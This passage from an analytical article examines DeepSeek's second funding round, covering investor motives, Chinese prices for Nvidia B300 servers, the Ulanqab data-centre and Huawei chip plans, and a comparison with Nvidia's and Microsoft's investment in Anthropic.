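The vetting makes the investors' stated motives less reliable. A company that knew DeepSeek preferred business partners had good reason to talk about cooperation, even if it mainly expected the shares to rise. The venture investor quoted by 叶 was looking for industrial links while trying to get into the round. So when people close to the deal say that most industrial investors cared about working with DeepSeek, they may partly be repeating what the companies said to get in.

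How DeepSeek chose its investors also weakens the case that the state steered the round, because the company kept its partnership structure even when that meant losing a state-owned investor.

### Nvidia servers at five times the American price

If industrial companies invested to win orders, DeepSeek's largest payments should go to them. That need not be true if they invested to profit from a listing, since a shareholder who only wants the share price to rise doesn't care who sells DeepSeek its chips.

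AI chips are probably DeepSeek's largest expense. According to 智东西's account of The Information's report, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four-month round. That was more than five times the price in most countries. American export controls bar Nvidia from selling these servers to China, so buyers there depend on traders who import them through other places.

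Two other sources give prices for the same type of server. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300*, an investigation of the trade in Shenzhen, gives the figures below for April, September and 10 October. 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) gives the June figure.

| Time in 2026 | Price in China of a server with eight B300 chips (million yuan) |
| --- | --- |
| April | 5.5 to 7 |
| Late June | over 8 |
| Start of the round, about July | about 15 |
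| September | over 15 |
| 10 October | over 17 |
| End of the round, late October | about 19 |

The figures all show the price rising to a similar level by autumn, but they differ on how it got there. For all of them to be right, the price would have had to almost double within a few weeks of late June and then barely move until September. Some of the difference may come from asking prices, which can be well above what anyone pays when fraud is common. 财经杂志 describes a market full of fraud, in which one middleman spent two months looking for servers without completing a sale.

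How much the round could buy depends heavily on the price. The calculation below gives upper limits because it assumes that all 105.5 billion yuan goes to servers, while DeepSeek also has to pay for buildings, electricity, networks and staff.

| Price per server | Servers | B300 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million yuan | 7,033 | about 56,300 |
| 19 million yuan | 5,553 | about 44,400 |
| US$550,000, the American factory price | about 28,700 | about 230,000 |

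DeepSeek can buy about a fifth fewer servers at 19 million yuan each than at 15 million. The export controls have a much larger effect than the price rise during the round, since DeepSeek could buy five times as many servers at the American price.

智东西 relays a claim that rising server prices helped persuade DeepSeek to double its fundraising target. Prices can't be the whole reason, because servers that cost 50 billion yuan at the lower price would cost about 63 billion at the higher one, which is still more than 40 billion short of the final sum. Some of the difference may be the reserve DeepSeek reportedly wanted in case the AI boom ends badly. According to 刘, DeepSeek raised the target twice because investors offered far more than it had expected. Both accounts can be true, since higher costs gave DeepSeek a use for more money and investors were eager to provide it.

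Almost none of the money spent on these servers would return to the investors. A server priced at 19 million yuan has an American factory price of about 3.7 million yuan. The other 80% or so goes to middlemen, transport, taxes and the other costs of getting the server into China. Higher memory prices explain little of the gap. Nvidia's largest customers have learned that servers shipping in early 2027 will often cost over 15% more because of memory prices, according to 财联社's *英伟达，服务器被曝涨价* (2026), but 15% of the American factory price is only about 0.6 million yuan.

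It isn't established that DeepSeek buys B300 servers from such traders. A person in the rental business told 叶 that DeepSeek still rented most of its computing in June. But rental companies have to recover what they paid for their servers, so DeepSeek would face the higher prices either way. Renting could benefit at least one indirect investor, Litong Electronics, which backs Monolith's fund and rents out AI servers, though there is no report that DeepSeek is a customer.

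### Who could earn money from the Inner Mongolia data centre

DeepSeek's largest known project is in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where it plans to add about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity. It will build part of this and lease the rest from other companies, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. DeepSeek wants the first part running in late 2027 or early 2028.

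投中网's *梁文锋的500亿，投向一座北方小城* (2026) cites Chinese brokers' estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs 160 to 170 billion yuan. The second round would cover less than two-thirds of that, and both rounds together would cover over 90% if DeepSeek spent the money on nothing else.

DeepSeek raised 51 billion yuan in its June round, but had reportedly spent about 11 billion on all its AI infrastructure in the first seven months of the year. So when 人民網日本語版's *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026) says DeepSeek put the June money into the project right away, it can only be describing a plan.

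The brokers also can't have based their estimate on Nvidia servers at Chinese prices. If each B300 server needs about 18 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 1-gigawatt site can power about 55,000 of them. At 19 million yuan each, they would cost about 1 trillion yuan. DeepSeek can afford a site of this size only with much cheaper chips.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the site. 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026) cites a quoted price of more than 250,000 yuan per chip. At that price, the order would exceed 40 billion yuan, or nearly two-fifths of the second round. The final price and delivery schedule are not public.

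DeepSeek won't spend that money all at once. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports that shortages of high-end memory and other parts limit this year's production of the chip to hundreds of thousands. Huawei also has other customers, so filling the order may take more than a year. The 160,000 chips would provide only part of the site's capacity, and DeepSeek intends to use them to run models rather than train them.

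DeepSeek's largest known purchase is from a company that isn't on the register, though some of the money should reach SMIC. Any money for the other investors would have to come from DeepSeek's remaining spending.

| Spending | Who gets the money first | Investors that could benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia servers | Traders, server makers and Nvidia | None known, except possibly Litong if DeepSeek rents |
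| Huawei chips | Huawei | SMIC |
| Leased data-centre space | Operators in Ulanqab | CATL's side through VNET; the telecom operators |
| Batteries and power equipment | Equipment makers | CATL |
| Network connections | Telecom operators | China Mobile and China Telecom |
| Electricity | The grid and power producers | None known |

Electricity would cost about 3.1 billion yuan a year if the full gigawatt ran all the time, assuming 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the price 虎嗅网 gives for some computing centres in the area.

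VNET, the data-centre operator in which CATL's affiliate owns a large stake, is well placed to rent space to DeepSeek. In late August it agreed to build 2 gigawatts of capacity in Ulanqab, according to 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026). But four other operators signed at the same time for another 4.3 gigawatts, and 快科技 doesn't report a contract between DeepSeek and any of these operators.

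A glut of data centres could make a connection to DeepSeek more valuable. The capacity operators have promised to build in Ulanqab grew from 3.3 to about 12.5 gigawatts within a year, 虎嗅网 reports, while China's AI computing centres use less than 30% of their chips' capacity on average. Operators may soon be competing for tenants, and a shareholder that knows Liang would then be useful to VNET. But DeepSeek could also use the glut to demand a low rent from whichever operator it picks.

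赛格大道's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) argues that DeepSeek had probably been using other firms' buildings in Ulanqab and is now moving into its own. That suits CATL better than the telecom operators, which would rather have DeepSeek as a tenant.

Even on a generous estimate, the profit from these orders would be small next to what the companies invested. Suppose a third of the cost of a 165-billion-yuan data centre, or 55 billion yuan, goes on buildings, power and networks. If DeepSeek's industrial investors won half of that work and kept a tenth of the revenue as profit, they would earn about 2.8 billion yuan between them, compared with the 55.6 billion they paid for their shares. That would add to their return, but it would be too little to make up for a bad investment.

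### How Nvidia's investment in Anthropic differs

American chip and cloud companies invest in AI developers that then buy from them. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to US$10 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to US$5 billion. In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to buying US$30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips. According to 降噪NoNoise, these chips are from two generations, Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

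In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, also put shares and chip orders in one agreement with OpenAI, but this time the customer gets shares in the supplier. OpenAI got the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips it installs.

| Feature | Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic | DeepSeek's second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
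| Investors sell the AI chips or computing the developer needs most | Yes | No; neither Nvidia nor Huawei is on the register |
| Developer promised to buy from the investors | Yes, US$30 billion | Not in the reported terms |
| Promised purchases compared with the investment | Twice as large | No reported figure |
| Investors could sell the developer something | Yes | Yes, for CATL, the operators and some chip companies |

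Profit margins explain much of the appeal for Nvidia. Its gross margin, the part of sales left after direct production costs, is about 75%, according to 财联社. If a US$10 billion investment brings in US$10 billion of chip orders that Nvidia would otherwise have lost, it earns back about US$7.5 billion before other expenses and still owns the shares. A supplier with a 10% margin would earn back only US$1 billion, so this kind of financing suits a chip designer much better than a battery maker or a telecom operator.

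Nvidia also has reason to think that investing in a developer can influence which chips it uses. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast that Nvidia made a mistake by not investing in Anthropic earlier. According to 降噪NoNoise, Anthropic needed billions of dollars at the time, got them from Google and Amazon, and now uses both companies' chips heavily.

An investor has the most influence when the developer can't easily raise money elsewhere. DeepSeek could, and it refused to negotiate even ordinary terms, so a request for guaranteed orders would probably have failed. Access to money can't be the only difference, though, because Anthropic also had plenty of willing investors by late 2025 and still made its commitment. Anthropic needed enormous amounts of computing, which Microsoft and Nvidia could supply. DeepSeek's main shortage is of advanced AI chips, which no company on its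 shareholder register sells. Zhu Yiming's memory companies come closest, since memory is also scarce.

### Whether shareholders get better contracts

If shares bring contracts, DeepSeek's investors should have agreements that similar companies without shares can't get. There should be no such difference if they invested to profit from the listing. There has been little evidence since June, and most of it comes from unnamed sources.

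| Company | DeepSeek shares | Reported relationship since June 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | None visible | At least 160,000 chips and joint work on server clusters | Planned |
| CITIC Securities | Yes | Preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing | Reportedly hired by September |
| Some internet platforms in the round | Yes | Business cooperation | Expected, with no companies or projects named |

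Huawei has the most substantial relationship with DeepSeek, although it is listed without shares. Besides the chip order, the two companies will jointly design Huawei's server clusters and tune them to process long texts faster and more cheaply, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Each cluster can link up to 8,192 chips. DeepSeek has said it expects to cut the price of its V4-Pro model considerably once the clusters are available in quantity.

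Shareholders are thought to be hoping for this kind of joint engineering. Huawei gets it because DeepSeek needs its chips. Shares may still be useful to a company like Midea, which has nothing DeepSeek needs as badly, but the best-documented way to work with DeepSeek's engineers is to sell DeepSeek something scarce.

CITIC Securities is the clearest case of an investor that also does business with DeepSeek. But it was already working for DeepSeek weeks before the round closed, so the work may have helped it get shares rather than the other way round.

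Elsewhere in China, some investors do trade with the companies they own shares in. 潮新闻 reports that two Alibaba companies own a combined 4.97% of the memory maker CXMT and that Alibaba's cloud business is an important CXMT customer. But a cloud company needs memory whether or not it owns shares in the manufacturer. The example shows that companies like to invest in businesses they already deal with, but it doesn't show that investing gets them contracts.

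The way DeepSeek picked its investors makes it hard to test whether owning shares leads a company to sign more contracts with it. If DeepSeek chose companies it already wanted to work with, they would sign more contracts than other companies even if the shares had no effect. Contract announcements from Meituan, vivo and Geely in 2027 would therefore not prove that investing paid off, because DeepSeek might have signed the same contracts without selling them any shares.

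Comparing investors with close competitors that didn't invest would help show the value of owning shares in DeepSeek. China Mobile and China Telecom can be compared with China Unicom, the state operator that didn't invest. If the two investors got DeepSeek's new models weeks before China Unicom, or received most of the rent DeepSeek pays for leased servers, that would be decent evidence that the shares matter. Comparing vivo with Xiaomi would be less useful, because Xiaomi competes with DeepSeek in developing models.

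DeepSeek's listing application should provide better data. A STAR Market prospectus normally has to disclose the company's five largest customers and suppliers in each period, with the amounts. Companies can ask to withhold names that are commercial secrets, and DeepSeek might do so for its chip suppliers. The figures would still show how much of its spending goes to a few suppliers, and readers could check any published names against the register.
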